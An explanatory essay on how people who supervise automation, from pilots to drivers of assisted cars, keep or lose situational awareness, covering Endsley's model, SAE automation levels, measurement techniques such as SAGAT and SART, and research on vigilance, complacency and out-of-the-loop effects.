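# Situational awareness of people who supervise automated systems, and the rules that preserve or undermine it

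## What a supervisor of automation has to be aware of

Situational awareness is knowing what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what will probably happen next. American fighter crews reportedly used the term after the wars in Korea and Vietnam for the quality that decided air combat. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, widely adopted it in the 1990s and have since applied it to air traffic controllers, anaesthetists, ships' officers, nuclear plant operators and drivers.

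Many pilots, operators and drivers now supervise a machine that does most of the job, and step in when it cannot continue. Lawmakers and standard-setters often treat these supervisors as the last safeguard, and have devised a range of measures to keep them able to step in. How much these measures can achieve depends on what a supervisor has to know at the moment of stepping in.

### Supervisory control

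Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. The report came out of a US National Research Council workshop, at a time when computers were taking over the routine control of aircraft and power plants.

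Supervisory control differs from manual control in that a computer stands between the person and the process. A driver in an ordinary car sees the car drift and corrects the steering, over and over, so driver and car form a single loop. Under supervisory control, the computer closes that loop by reading the sensors, working out the correction and moving the steering or the valve itself. The person sets the starting conditions, receives information and makes an occasional adjustment. Sheridan and Hennessy also describe a form in which the computer turns a person's commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback, which leaves the person with even less information. Both forms reduce the operator's manual work, but the system still depends on human decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them. In 1984 the workshop's members conceded that they knew little about how such errors arise,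 although government and industry were adopting the technology.

In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Planning and programming come before the machine starts, and most of the learning comes afterwards. While the machine is running, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, decide whether it calls for a person, and intervene. Each step depends on the one before. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* likens the machine to a talented assistant, and points out that an operator must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs human skill. The comparison is useful but limited, because a confused human assistant will usually ask for help. An automated system can go wrong without producing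 any alert, which leaves the supervisor to notice the problem unaided.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

The engineer Mica Endsley gave the first formal definition of situational awareness in 1988, and her account is still the most widely cited. She distinguishes three levels. The first, perception, is noticing the relevant elements of the surroundings and their current condition. The second, comprehension, is combining these elements to understand what they mean for the task. The third, projection, is using that understanding to predict how the situation will develop in the near future.

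Each level depends on the one below it, but a person can perceive something without understanding it. Understanding depends largely on what Endsley and others call a mental model, the knowledge of how something works that a person has built up through experience. People can hold and combine only a few pieces of new information at once. An experienced operator largely avoids this limit by recognising a familiar pattern and recalling what it means and how it usually turns out, while a novice has to work this out piece by piece. Goals and expectations also direct attention, so a person who expects nothing to happen is less likely to look in the right place.

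Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the process of acquiring it and from the decision that follows. A person may understand a situation well and still choose badly. Critics have questioned whether the concept explains errors or only renames them, and the answer depends largely on how awareness is measured.

### A driver approaching roadworks

A driver is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour on a motorway in a car with assisted driving. The car controls its speed and uses a camera to steer between the painted lines, but the driver must monitor throughout. Some way ahead, contractors have removed the markings, and a row of cones leads traffic one lane to the left. A lorry is travelling in that lane, slightly behind the car.

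At the level of perception, the driver has to see the warning sign, the cones, the bare asphalt where the lane lines stop, and the lorry in the mirror. Comprehension means understanding how these things relate to each other and to the car. The cones show that the lane is ending. The driver also has to know, without a road sign to explain it, that the steering assistance relies on the lines that are about to stop. Projection means predicting what will happen next. In five seconds the car will have covered roughly 140 metres. By then it may be heading straight for the cones, or the steering assistance may have dropped out, and the lorry may be in the space the driver needs to move into. A driver who foresees this will take the wheel and slow down before reaching the first cone.

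Now suppose the driver is watching the road and sees everything, but assumes that the car will follow the cones, as any human driver would. The driver's perception is complete, but their comprehension has failed, so their projection of what the car will do is wrong. A passenger would notice no difference between the two drivers until the car failed to turn.

### Knowing what the automation is doing

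The second driver is mistaken about the car more than about the road. Supervisors therefore need mode awareness, which means knowing what the automation is doing now, what it will do next and what it has stopped doing. Endsley's levels apply here too. The driver must see the symbol on the dashboard, know what the car does and does not do while it is lit, and foresee when it will change. In the roadworks case, the driver needs to know whether the steering assistance is still active or went off at the last bend while the speed control stayed on. The driver needs just as much to know whether the car will respond to the missing lines by holding its course, following the vehicle in front or handing back the steering.

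Pilots faced this problem well before drivers did. Aviation researchers have been writing since the late 1980s about "automation surprises", in which the automation does something its supervisor did not expect.

A warning from the machine does not always give the supervisor enough notice. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies the usual vocabulary for automated cars, gives the example of a steering feature that can no longer reliably detect lane markings because of a camera fault. The feature displays a malfunction message in the centre console and disengages at the same moment, so the driver must resume steering immediately, with no time to look up and work out what is happening.

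The driver may not get even that message at the roadworks. The standard reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions and excludes passing lapses caused by the design limits of a driver support feature. By this definition, an assisted car that briefly loses track of its lane where the lines are missing has not suffered a failure. The standard also states that such a feature cannot recognise or respond to some events. The feature can hardly warn of an event it does not recognise, so the driver has to rely on their own knowledge of its limits.

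### Who monitors and who takes over

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, which are unrelated to Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. For the supervisor, the SAE levels differ mainly in how they divide the work between the person and the system.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who monitors the road | Who takes over when the automation cannot continue |
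|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Does not arise |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (assisted driving) | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | System | System | A person, on request |
| 4 and 5 | System | System | System |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver watches both the road and the feature, corrects the feature's mistakes, and takes over immediately whenever necessary. At Level 3 the car itself monitors the road within defined limits, such as heavy traffic on certain motorways. If it is about to exceed those limits or detects a fault in itself, it issues a transition demand, a timed alert for the person to resume driving, and then keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Levels 4 and 5 the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, and the people inside are passengers. Unlike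 Level 4, Level 5 has no built-in restriction to particular roads or conditions.

SAE International uses "supervise" only for Levels 1 and 2, because those are the only levels where the driver continuously checks the system's performance. In the broader sense common in human factors, the person in a Level 3 car is still a supervisor because they may have to intervene.

The standard describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are faded or missing for a short stretch, the feature compensates by other means, such as using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead, and the person in the driver's seat need not know that anything has happened. When the lines disappear for longer, the feature issues a request to intervene. By then it has detected the problem and determined that a person is needed, but the person has only the seconds that remain to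 acquire the perception, comprehension and projection needed to intervene.

In this classification, a level belongs to whichever feature is running, not to the car. The same vehicle can offer Level 3 in a traffic jam and nothing above Level 1 once the jam clears, so the person at the wheel needs mode awareness to keep track of which role is theirs. The levels also express the manufacturer's design intention and describe how people should behave, so a feature's level shows who should be watching or ready to take over, but not whether anyone is. According to SAE International, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the user responsible for taking over.

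The scheme has attracted enough criticism that *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) is devoted to its evolution, critics and future. The equivalent international document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision. Even so, the scheme's division between watching and being ready is still the best starting point for the rules on driving.

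### Monitoring and receptivity

Monitoring means continuously watching the surroundings and the system to notice problems oneself. Receptivity is the ability to notice and answer an alert without having watched for it. SAE International gives the example of a person who becomes aware of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without necessarily having monitored it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, must watch both the road and the cruise control rather than wait for an alert. Level 2 requires monitoring, while Level 3 requires only receptivity. Some traffic laws have also adopted the concept of receptivity.

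Monitoring requires sampling the scene often enough to keep one's picture of it current. Drivers of ordinary cars look away briefly to read signs or tune the radio and still drive competently, and under the standard, monitoring the road does not require watching it continuously.

Receptivity covers obvious failures as well as alerts from the automation. If a front tyre bursts in a Level 3 car, the car pulls sharply to one side, and the person must respond whether or not the car issues a request. If the glass falls out of a side mirror, nobody expects the person to notice, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the automated driving. A receptive person can therefore deal with a loud or obvious failure, but has no protection against a silent one that leaves the car moving smoothly in the wrong direction.

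An alert conveys little information. People who hear the fire alarm know that there may be a fire somewhere in the building, but they still have to find out where it is and which staircase is clear. Likewise, a transition demand gets a driver's attention but does not by itself show where the lorry is.

### What rules can secure

In everyday speech, "paying attention" covers several separate conditions: being awake, watching the road, understanding the situation, and being able to act. A driver may be awake but reading messages. Another may be watching the road but misunderstand it, like the driver who trusted the car to follow the cones. A third may understand the danger but be unable to act because the seat is reclined, both hands are full, or years of automated driving have left little practice in steering through a narrow lane. A driver can also meet a later condition without meeting all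 the earlier ones. A driver who glances at the mirror keeps a usable picture of the road ahead for a moment, and the user of a Level 3 car may be awake and fully able to act while watching a film.

The rules meant to keep supervisors ready take several forms. Some set technical requirements for the machine, such as a warning that sounds when a driver's hands leave the wheel. Others place a duty on a person, such as staying ready to respond. Permissions let a person look away while the car drives itself, and staffing rules set how many people must be on watch or how many vehicles one remote operator may oversee.

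Each form of rule covers only part of what the supervisor needs. A steering-wheel sensor can detect a resting hand, which is some evidence that the driver is able to act but very little evidence of where they are looking. A camera that tracks the eyes can show whether they are open and where they point, but it cannot directly show whether the driver understands the situation. A legal duty can in principle cover every condition, but it depends on people recognising when they no longer meet it, and a driver who misreads the roadworks thinks nothing is wrong. A staffing rule can put a second person on watch without ensuring that either person understands what the machine is about to do. Unlike the other rules, a permission to look away gives up the driver's current picture of the road, and safety then depends on the driver being awake, hearing the alert and rebuilding that picture in time.

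## How situational awareness is measured, and what the measures miss

Researchers cannot observe situational awareness directly, so they infer it from what people answer, report or do. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a survey of 14 systematic reviews that together cover at least 477 studies, counts 38 measurement tools. Some rely on expert observers who rate a team at work. These are common in operating theatres, where colleagues talk and act in plain view, but an observer learns little from watching a driver sit quietly in a car that steers itself. For supervisors of automation, researchers mostly ask questions, collect self-ratings or record signals from the eyes and body.

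### Freezing the task and asking questions

Mica Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, in 1988. Researchers first list the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision depends on, and they write questions about that information. They then run the task in a simulator, stop it at a moment the participant cannot predict, blank the displays and ask the questions.

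*Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (Kaber, 2000) describes the procedure in a NASA-funded simulator of the MD-11 airliner. When the software froze the flight, it hid the instruments and opened a screen of questions. Experimenters could choose from about 45 questions, 20 on perception, 16 on comprehension and 9 on projection. A pilot might have to state the heading, altitude or airspeed. The software stored the answers for comparison with the aircraft's recorded state when the flight froze, and the pilot's score was the percentage correct. After the last question, the instruments reappeared and the flight resumed.

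Suppose researchers build the roadworks described earlier into a driving simulator and freeze it about five seconds before the first cone. They ask four questions at each of Endsley's three levels. The scores below are invented.

| Level | Example question | Correct answer | Driver's answer | Driver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is there a vehicle in the lane to your left? | Yes, a lorry | Yes, a lorry | 4 of 4 |
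| Comprehension | Does your lane close ahead? | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| Projection | If you do nothing, where will the car be in five seconds? | At the cones | In the left-hand lane | 1 of 4 |

This driver has seen the hazards and largely understood them, but does not anticipate what the car will do. Another driver might reach the same total of 8 out of 12 with scores of 2, 3 and 3, having overlooked several details but foreseen the danger. The first driver needs to learn how the steering assistance works or to have a display of the car's intended path, while the second may need to scan the road more thoroughly. A combined score would hide this difference, which is why *Measuring Situation Awareness* advises against adding the levels together. With only four questions per level, one lucky guess raises a score by 25 percentage points, so an experiment needs many drivers and several freezes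 to produce reliable averages.

The same survey recommends waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, spacing freezes at random intervals of three to six minutes, and keeping each to two minutes or less. Researchers often break such rules for convenience, for instance by asking all the questions at the end of the run, when participants have to answer from older memories.

Even a careful freeze may alter what it measures. Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected in the 1990s that a question can remind people of something or suggest that it matters. A driver who expects questions may also watch the road more closely than one on the way to work. Blanking the displays penalises an operator who has not memorised a value but knows exactly where to find it. Prior knowledge can also distort the results. Kaber's team planned to have private pilots fly a recreation of the situation that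 preceded an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The team ruled out such a scenario for airline pilots because they would probably already know about the accident and its causes.

### Asking while the task continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks one question at a time without freezing the simulation or hiding the displays. Participants may postpone a question until they have time for it. Researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it takes, reasoning that people who already know the answer, or know where to look for it, will respond faster than people who have to search.

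Response time reflects whether people know where to find information, but it also depends on how busy they are. If participants postpone questions until a quiet moment, the most demanding moments go unsampled. In a car, a question can also alert drivers to something they had missed or forgotten. A driver who has forgotten a lorry on the left will look in the mirror when asked "Is there a vehicle to your left?" and see it.

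*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM. One criterion was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference that the researchers expected, such as one between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that applied it as intended. SPAM did so in 64 per cent. Surprisingly, SPAM was also more disruptive, although it was meant to spare people the interruption. It worsened performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that used it, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such effects found any.

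These figures favour SAGAT, but they come from its inventor. Endsley drew on more than 200 studies by many researchers, which partly addresses the concern about independence. But she counted a method as sensitive when it confirmed what the experimenters expected, and journals may be more willing to publish experiments with such results. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues have separately warned that her way of filtering results by statistical significance can exaggerate how well awareness predicts performance. Evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results is also limited. One study of nursing students reported internal consistency, the extent to which questions in a test agree with each other, of 0.37 to 0.72, when researchers usually want at least 0.7.

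Awareness scores predict performance only modestly. A meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness, found that the average associations with performance were all roughly medium. By the usual convention, a medium correlation is about 0.3, which would leave about nine-tenths of the variation in performance unexplained.

### Asking people to rate themselves

Self-rating is much cheaper. The best-known questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which R. M. Taylor developed from the accounts of aircrew and published in 1990. After the task, participants rate how much the situation demanded of their attention (D), how much attention they could supply (S) and how well they understood what was happening (U). The score is

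SART = U − (D − S).

The score rises with the understanding people report and falls when the task demanded more attention than they had available. The questions have no right answers, so the same form works for pilots, nurses and drivers.

The formula can give a higher score to a driver who has missed a danger than to one who has noticed it. For example, two hypothetical drivers at the roadworks rate their understanding (U), the demand on their attention (D) and their supply of attention (S) from 1 to 7. The first believes that the car will follow the cones, finds the drive easy and reports U = 6, D = 2 and S = 5, for a score of 9. The second has realised that the car is about to go straight on and that a lorry is in the way. This driver reports the same understanding and supply of attention but a demand of 6, for a score of 5.

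Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, compared subjective ratings of awareness with the objective measures SAGAT and SPAM. A few studies found moderate correlations between SART and these measures, but most found no significant correlation. SART scores did correlate with ratings of workload and with people's confidence in their own awareness. Performance also affects the ratings, since participants who have just done well tend to assume that they knew what was going on.

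Workload and awareness often move in opposite directions. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. A rating that mostly records how busy people felt can therefore appear to track awareness in one experiment but not in another.

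Self-ratings are still useful as a measure of confidence. In a technique called QUASA, people answer true-or-false questions about the situation and say how sure they are of each answer. In one study, people who gave higher SART ratings were more confident in their QUASA answers but got fewer of them right. One study is not enough to show how common this is, but the pattern matters for supervision because people decide when to check a machine partly by judging how much they already know. Someone who overrates that knowledge may see no need to check again.

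### Inferring awareness from the eyes and body

Sensors can record continuously and, unlike questions and ratings, do not need the person's cooperation. The most common method is eye tracking, in which a camera records where people look, for how long and in what order. Researchers then calculate, for example, the number of glances at the mirror or the time spent looking at the road ahead, and test whether these rise and fall with a direct measure of awareness.

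Eye tracking has had mixed results as a measure of situational awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a review in which ten studies compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation. Eye movements mainly show what people perceive, not whether they understand it or can project what will happen next. Changing light, glasses and individual differences also affect the recordings. In a review of eye tracking among drivers, only 12 per cent of the studies took place on roads or in other real-life settings.

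*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) tested whether a wider set of sensors could do better. (The Endsley here is Tristan, not Mica.) Thirty-one people aged 20 to 38 did a simplified flying task for 24 minutes. They watched dials and warning lights, retuned radios on instruction, kept fuel tanks within limits and took over the steering when an autopilot failed. Six kinds of sensor recorded their eye movements, brain waves, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance.

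The task froze twelve times at irregular intervals. After each freeze, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, drawn from a bank of 91. A perception question might be whether a certain pump was on, a comprehension question whether the level in a tank was rising, and a projection question whether the tank's level would pass its lower limit within 30 seconds. The researchers adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions, averaged them over three successive freezes and built statistical models to predict the averages from the sensor data.

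They judged the models by Q², which compares predictions with scores withheld while the models were built. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average.

| What the model predicts | One model drawing on all six sensors | Six single-sensor models, weighted and combined | Brain waves and eye tracking only, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
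| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total score | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals carry some information about awareness. When Smith and colleagues shuffled the awareness scores among the recordings 50 times, none of the resulting models did as well. But the predictions were still rough. The combined six-sensor model missed the total score by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with about 0.82 for the shuffled versions. Predictions of comprehension were particularly unstable, ranging from no predictive value to some depending on how the researchers combined the same data. The researchers concluded that the models may not yet be useful for intervening in real time.

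The models could well perform worse in a car. The researchers trained and tested them on different moments from the same 31 people, so the results do not measure how well the models would work on new people. Each score was an average over neighbouring freezes, so a withheld score shared some of its answers with scores used in training, which may have inflated the models' measured accuracy. The most informative sensor was a set of 16 wet scalp electrodes, which take a long time to fit and are easily disturbed by movement.

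### Whether the concept explains anything

The difficulty of measuring situational awareness has contributed to a dispute about whether the concept is sound. John Flach warned in 1995 that explanations based on it can be circular. For example, saying that a driver hit traffic cones because the driver had lost situational awareness explains nothing if the only evidence of that loss is that the driver hit the cones.

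In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism. They argued that the field had adopted everyday notions that replace one label with another, fit almost any event and are hard to prove wrong. Such labels appeal most after an accident, when investigators know which cue was decisive and can easily fault the operator for missing it, although at the time it was one among many. Dekker has since cautioned that "loss of situation awareness" can become a way to blame practitioners.

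Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness can be checked against the facts. For example, researchers can compare which lane the driver believes the lorry is in with its actual lane, before anything goes wrong. Like Endsley, the three separated awareness from the decision that follows. They also separated it from workload, which matters in practice because poor awareness may call for a clearer display, while excessive workload may call for fewer tasks.

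This reply is convincing for experiments. SAGAT produces a score that does not depend on the outcome, and the medium-sized associations with performance are weaker than one would expect if awareness were only another name for performing well. The reply is much less convincing for accident reports. Investigators have no SAGAT score from before the crash, so they usually have to infer the driver's awareness from the outcome, and Flach's circle is hard to avoid unless eye recordings, control inputs or conversations provide independent evidence.

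### Awareness of the whole system

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues object to a different assumption, that awareness sits inside one person's head. In their theory of distributed situational awareness, it belongs to a whole system of people and equipment. Each member holds the part its role requires, and the system works when the right part reaches the right member in time. An airliner's crew members don't all need to know the same things, and the instruments hold some of the information for them.

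To study this, researchers draw a network of the pieces of information in use, such as "lane closed", "markings missing" and "lorry alongside". They link related pieces and mark who or what holds each one at each stage. At the roadworks, the road authority's database might contain the closure, the car's software might detect that the lines are fading, and the driver might have seen the lorry. Together they hold everything needed to avoid the collision, but the software has no means of passing its part to the driver. Researchers who tested only the driver would attribute the problem to the driver's projection and overlook this missing connection, which a manufacturer can repair.

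The approach is better at explaining how information travels than at producing a score. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools for whole systems, and the studies it examined mostly modelled awareness instead of measuring it. The approach also can't fully replace the older one, because a camera can detect fading lines without understanding what they mean for the lorry, and when the car hands back the steering, one person has to understand enough to act.

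### Why rules fall back on hands and gaze

Mantua (2023) notes in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that systems under test are often required to maintain or improve situational awareness, yet testers have no single standardised method or metric for measuring it.

A measure used in a rule for cars on public roads must meet further requirements. It must work continuously, on drivers who have no special training and wear no sensors, and it must produce a result that a manufacturer can build into software and an inspector can reproduce. SAGAT cannot meet these requirements because it involves pausing the task, which is impossible in traffic. SPAM-style questions would distract the driver, and self-rating relies on the driver's own judgement, which may be unreliable. Scalp electrodes are impractical for an ordinary commute.

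Hands on the wheel, open eyes and the direction of gaze do meet the conditions, and regulators have settled for them. A camera can detect some failures of awareness fairly reliably, because a driver who has not looked at the road for ten seconds almost certainly has an outdated picture of it. But a camera cannot confirm that a driver understands the situation. The driver in the SAGAT example, whose hands were on the wheel and whose eyes were on the cones, would pass all of these checks.

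## How supervising an automated system wears awareness down

A driver who knows exactly what the steering assistance can and cannot do may still overlook the end of the lane markings after an hour without problems. Researchers describe such a supervisor as "out of the loop", meaning that the person no longer follows the task closely enough to take over well. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, attributes this condition partly to lost skill and partly to lost situational awareness. She traces the loss of awareness to lapses in vigilance and monitoring, changes in the feedback people receive, and a shift from active to passive processing of information. Studies of drivers also point to people taking up other activities when they have little to do.

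### Watching for something that rarely happens

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He asked people to follow a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps, and to report the occasional double step. Within the first half-hour they began to miss noticeably more of the double steps.

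Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People in vigilance experiments continue to detect some signals after the half-hour, so her description of monitoring for unlikely faults as "humanly impossible" is too strong. But a supervisor who catches most faults at the start of a shift and fewer an hour later is still a weak last safeguard.

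In driving simulators, people who supervised a partly automated car for 40 minutes detected fewer hazards as the drive went on. They did worse when researchers gave them more events to inspect or made it harder to predict where a hazard would appear, and they reported high workload and stress. These results fit the theory that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention better than they fit boredom as an explanation. If that theory is right, a busier display, which might relieve boredom, could make the decline steeper.

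### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar process industries. In her article, she reasons about what is left for people to do once engineers have automated everything they can, and she reports no experiment of her own.

She argued that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him from the system. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection with little support. The operator mostly checks that the automation works and, when it does not, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

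An operator who runs a process by hand remembers his earlier predictions and decisions about it as well as the current readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, which makes taking over difficult. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly rescue an automated plant has no time to prepare this way and must act on minimal information. His manual skill and knowledge of the plant also fade if he rarely uses them, a concern revived by the 2009 crash of Air France 447. Yet a takeover usually means that something is wrong, so he needs more skill than average and fewer distractions.

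Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person can and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot verify those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge asked why anyone should rely on human judgement to approve the decisions if it was too poor to make them.

An alarm can relieve the operator of constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off at Detroit with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. The system that should have warned the crew had failed, and according to Endsley the crew were unaware of either problem. Making operators keep a log of the readings is a traditional way to enforce attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

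Bainbridge concluded that automating a process paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling it could do. The argument applies most strongly where stopping is dangerous. She acknowledged that if a plant can shut itself down cheaply, the operator has time to work out what happened. But an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

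Bainbridge also claimed that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Psychologists took about a decade to test this prediction under controlled conditions.

### Complacency about automation that usually works

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too rarely because it usually works. It differs from automation bias, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it.

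In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three jobs on one computer screen, loosely modelled on a cockpit. The participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick, held fuel tanks at set levels and supervised software that monitored four gauges. When a gauge went out of range, the software normally turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it failed to react, and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to spot the misplaced pointer and press a key.

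Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they would have to catch what it missed.

Participants whose software alternated in reliability improved quickly, and after the fourth block they were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in every block after the first. The researchers turned the software off for the last 20 minutes of the experiment. The constant-reliability group then detected more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

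The group that caught more faults did just as well at steering and fuel management, so the constant-reliability group gained nothing measurable by checking the gauges less effectively. This supports the "too seldom" in the definition. Without that comparison, one could argue that looking less often was sensible, because the participants had two other jobs, the researchers had told them to focus on those jobs, and the automated system mostly took care of itself.

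Constant reliability had this effect whether the software caught 14 faults or 9. Participants seem to have settled into a fixed view of the software early on, even when it was missing almost half the faults. This makes it harder to claim that complacency increases steadily with reliability, at least within this range. Both versions of the software were far less reliable than a commercial autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would remain a problem in systems that work between 99 and 100 per cent of the time, but they did not test such a system.

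The effect depends on the supervisor having other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people, apparently including the 24 already described. When supervising the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the software was. This may explain why Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone found no such loss in 1989, when people monitored a simulated air traffic display with the help of a fallible computer aid. It also suggests that a driver who only supervises may be safer than one who is also trying to follow a phone call.

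### Approving decisions instead of making them

A supervisor who keeps watching may still understand less than someone who does the job by hand. In 1995 Mica Endsley and E. O. Kiris published an experiment designed to separate this effect from inattention. Participants worked on a car navigation problem with or without an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The experiment compared five levels of control.

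| Level of control | The expert system | The participant |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Played no part | Made the decision alone |
| Decision support | Recommended an option | Made the decision, with or without following the advice |
| Consent | Chose an option | Had to agree before it took effect |
| Veto | Chose an option and carried it out | Could stop it |
| Full automation | Chose an option and carried it out | Could not intervene |

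When the expert system in Endsley and Kiris's experiment failed, all participants had to make decisions unaided. Those who had been relying on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually throughout. They had also scored lower on how well they understood the situation, but their ratings of how hard they were working did not differ reliably. The intermediate levels of control did less damage than full automation.

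Participants under automation knew the basic facts about as well as those who had worked manually, but their comprehension of what the facts meant for the choice of route was weaker. If they had simply stopped looking, they should have missed the facts as well, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People who have to choose a route must compare the options, and they come to understand them by doing so, whereas people who only approve a route can skip the comparison. Similarly, memory research has found that people remember words they have produced themselves better than words they have only read.

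The participants were students with a single task, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect would be among professionals or in a moving car. Endsley and David Kaber extended the approach in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using a faster-moving control task and ten levels of automation. People recovered most slowly from a failure when they had been queuing actions for the computer to carry out. But their awareness tended to rise with automation. Having less work can free people to look around, though whether they do depends partly on what else competes for their attention.

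Short spells of automation may also do little lasting harm. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three cockpit tasks for ten minutes and then handed it back, and repeated this cycle four times. Participants performed about as well after each handover as before. But while the automation was running, they noticed only a quarter to a half of the small deviations the researchers had planted in it.

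### Losing the signals that come with doing the work

A driver who steers by hand feels changes in how the car handles. If a tyre is slowly losing air, the car begins to pull to one side, and the driver corrects it and may wonder why. Steering assistance can make the same correction without the driver feeling anything. By the time the pull exceeds what the assistance can counter, the tyre may be nearly flat, and the driver has had no warning.

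Bainbridge described this problem in process plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Closer attention would not help much, because the display shows the corrected value, which looks normal. She recommended that the automation also monitor the process for unusual movements and that it fail obviously. This goes against the engineering instinct to make systems degrade gradually, which is convenient for the user except when a person has to notice the degradation.

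Displays can also replace the information that people would gather for themselves. Endsley uses the Cali crash of 1995 as an example. The pilots of a Boeing 757 meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. They entered R in the flight computer, but its database assigned that letter to a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The pilots took more than a minute to notice that they were off course and several more to work out why. The display showed their programmed route clearly but not the height of the surrounding terrain, and the aircraft kept descending while they dealt with the course error.

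Endsley also attributes the crash to trust, a heavy workload and the awkwardness of reprogramming the computer, so the crash doesn't show how much lost feedback contributed on its own. It does show how a clear, precise display can make a wrong picture convincing. Pilots navigating by paper chart would have had to compare the chart with other evidence of their position, and might have caught the error.

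### Whether more automation always means a worse recovery

Many researchers call this risk the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. On this view, more automation improves performance while it works but makes matters worse when it fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea by combining 18 experiments, including the two by Endsley and her co-authors.

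Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch's team ranked these from least to most automated and ranked the results from lowest to highest, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between their results was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and close to 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

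| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

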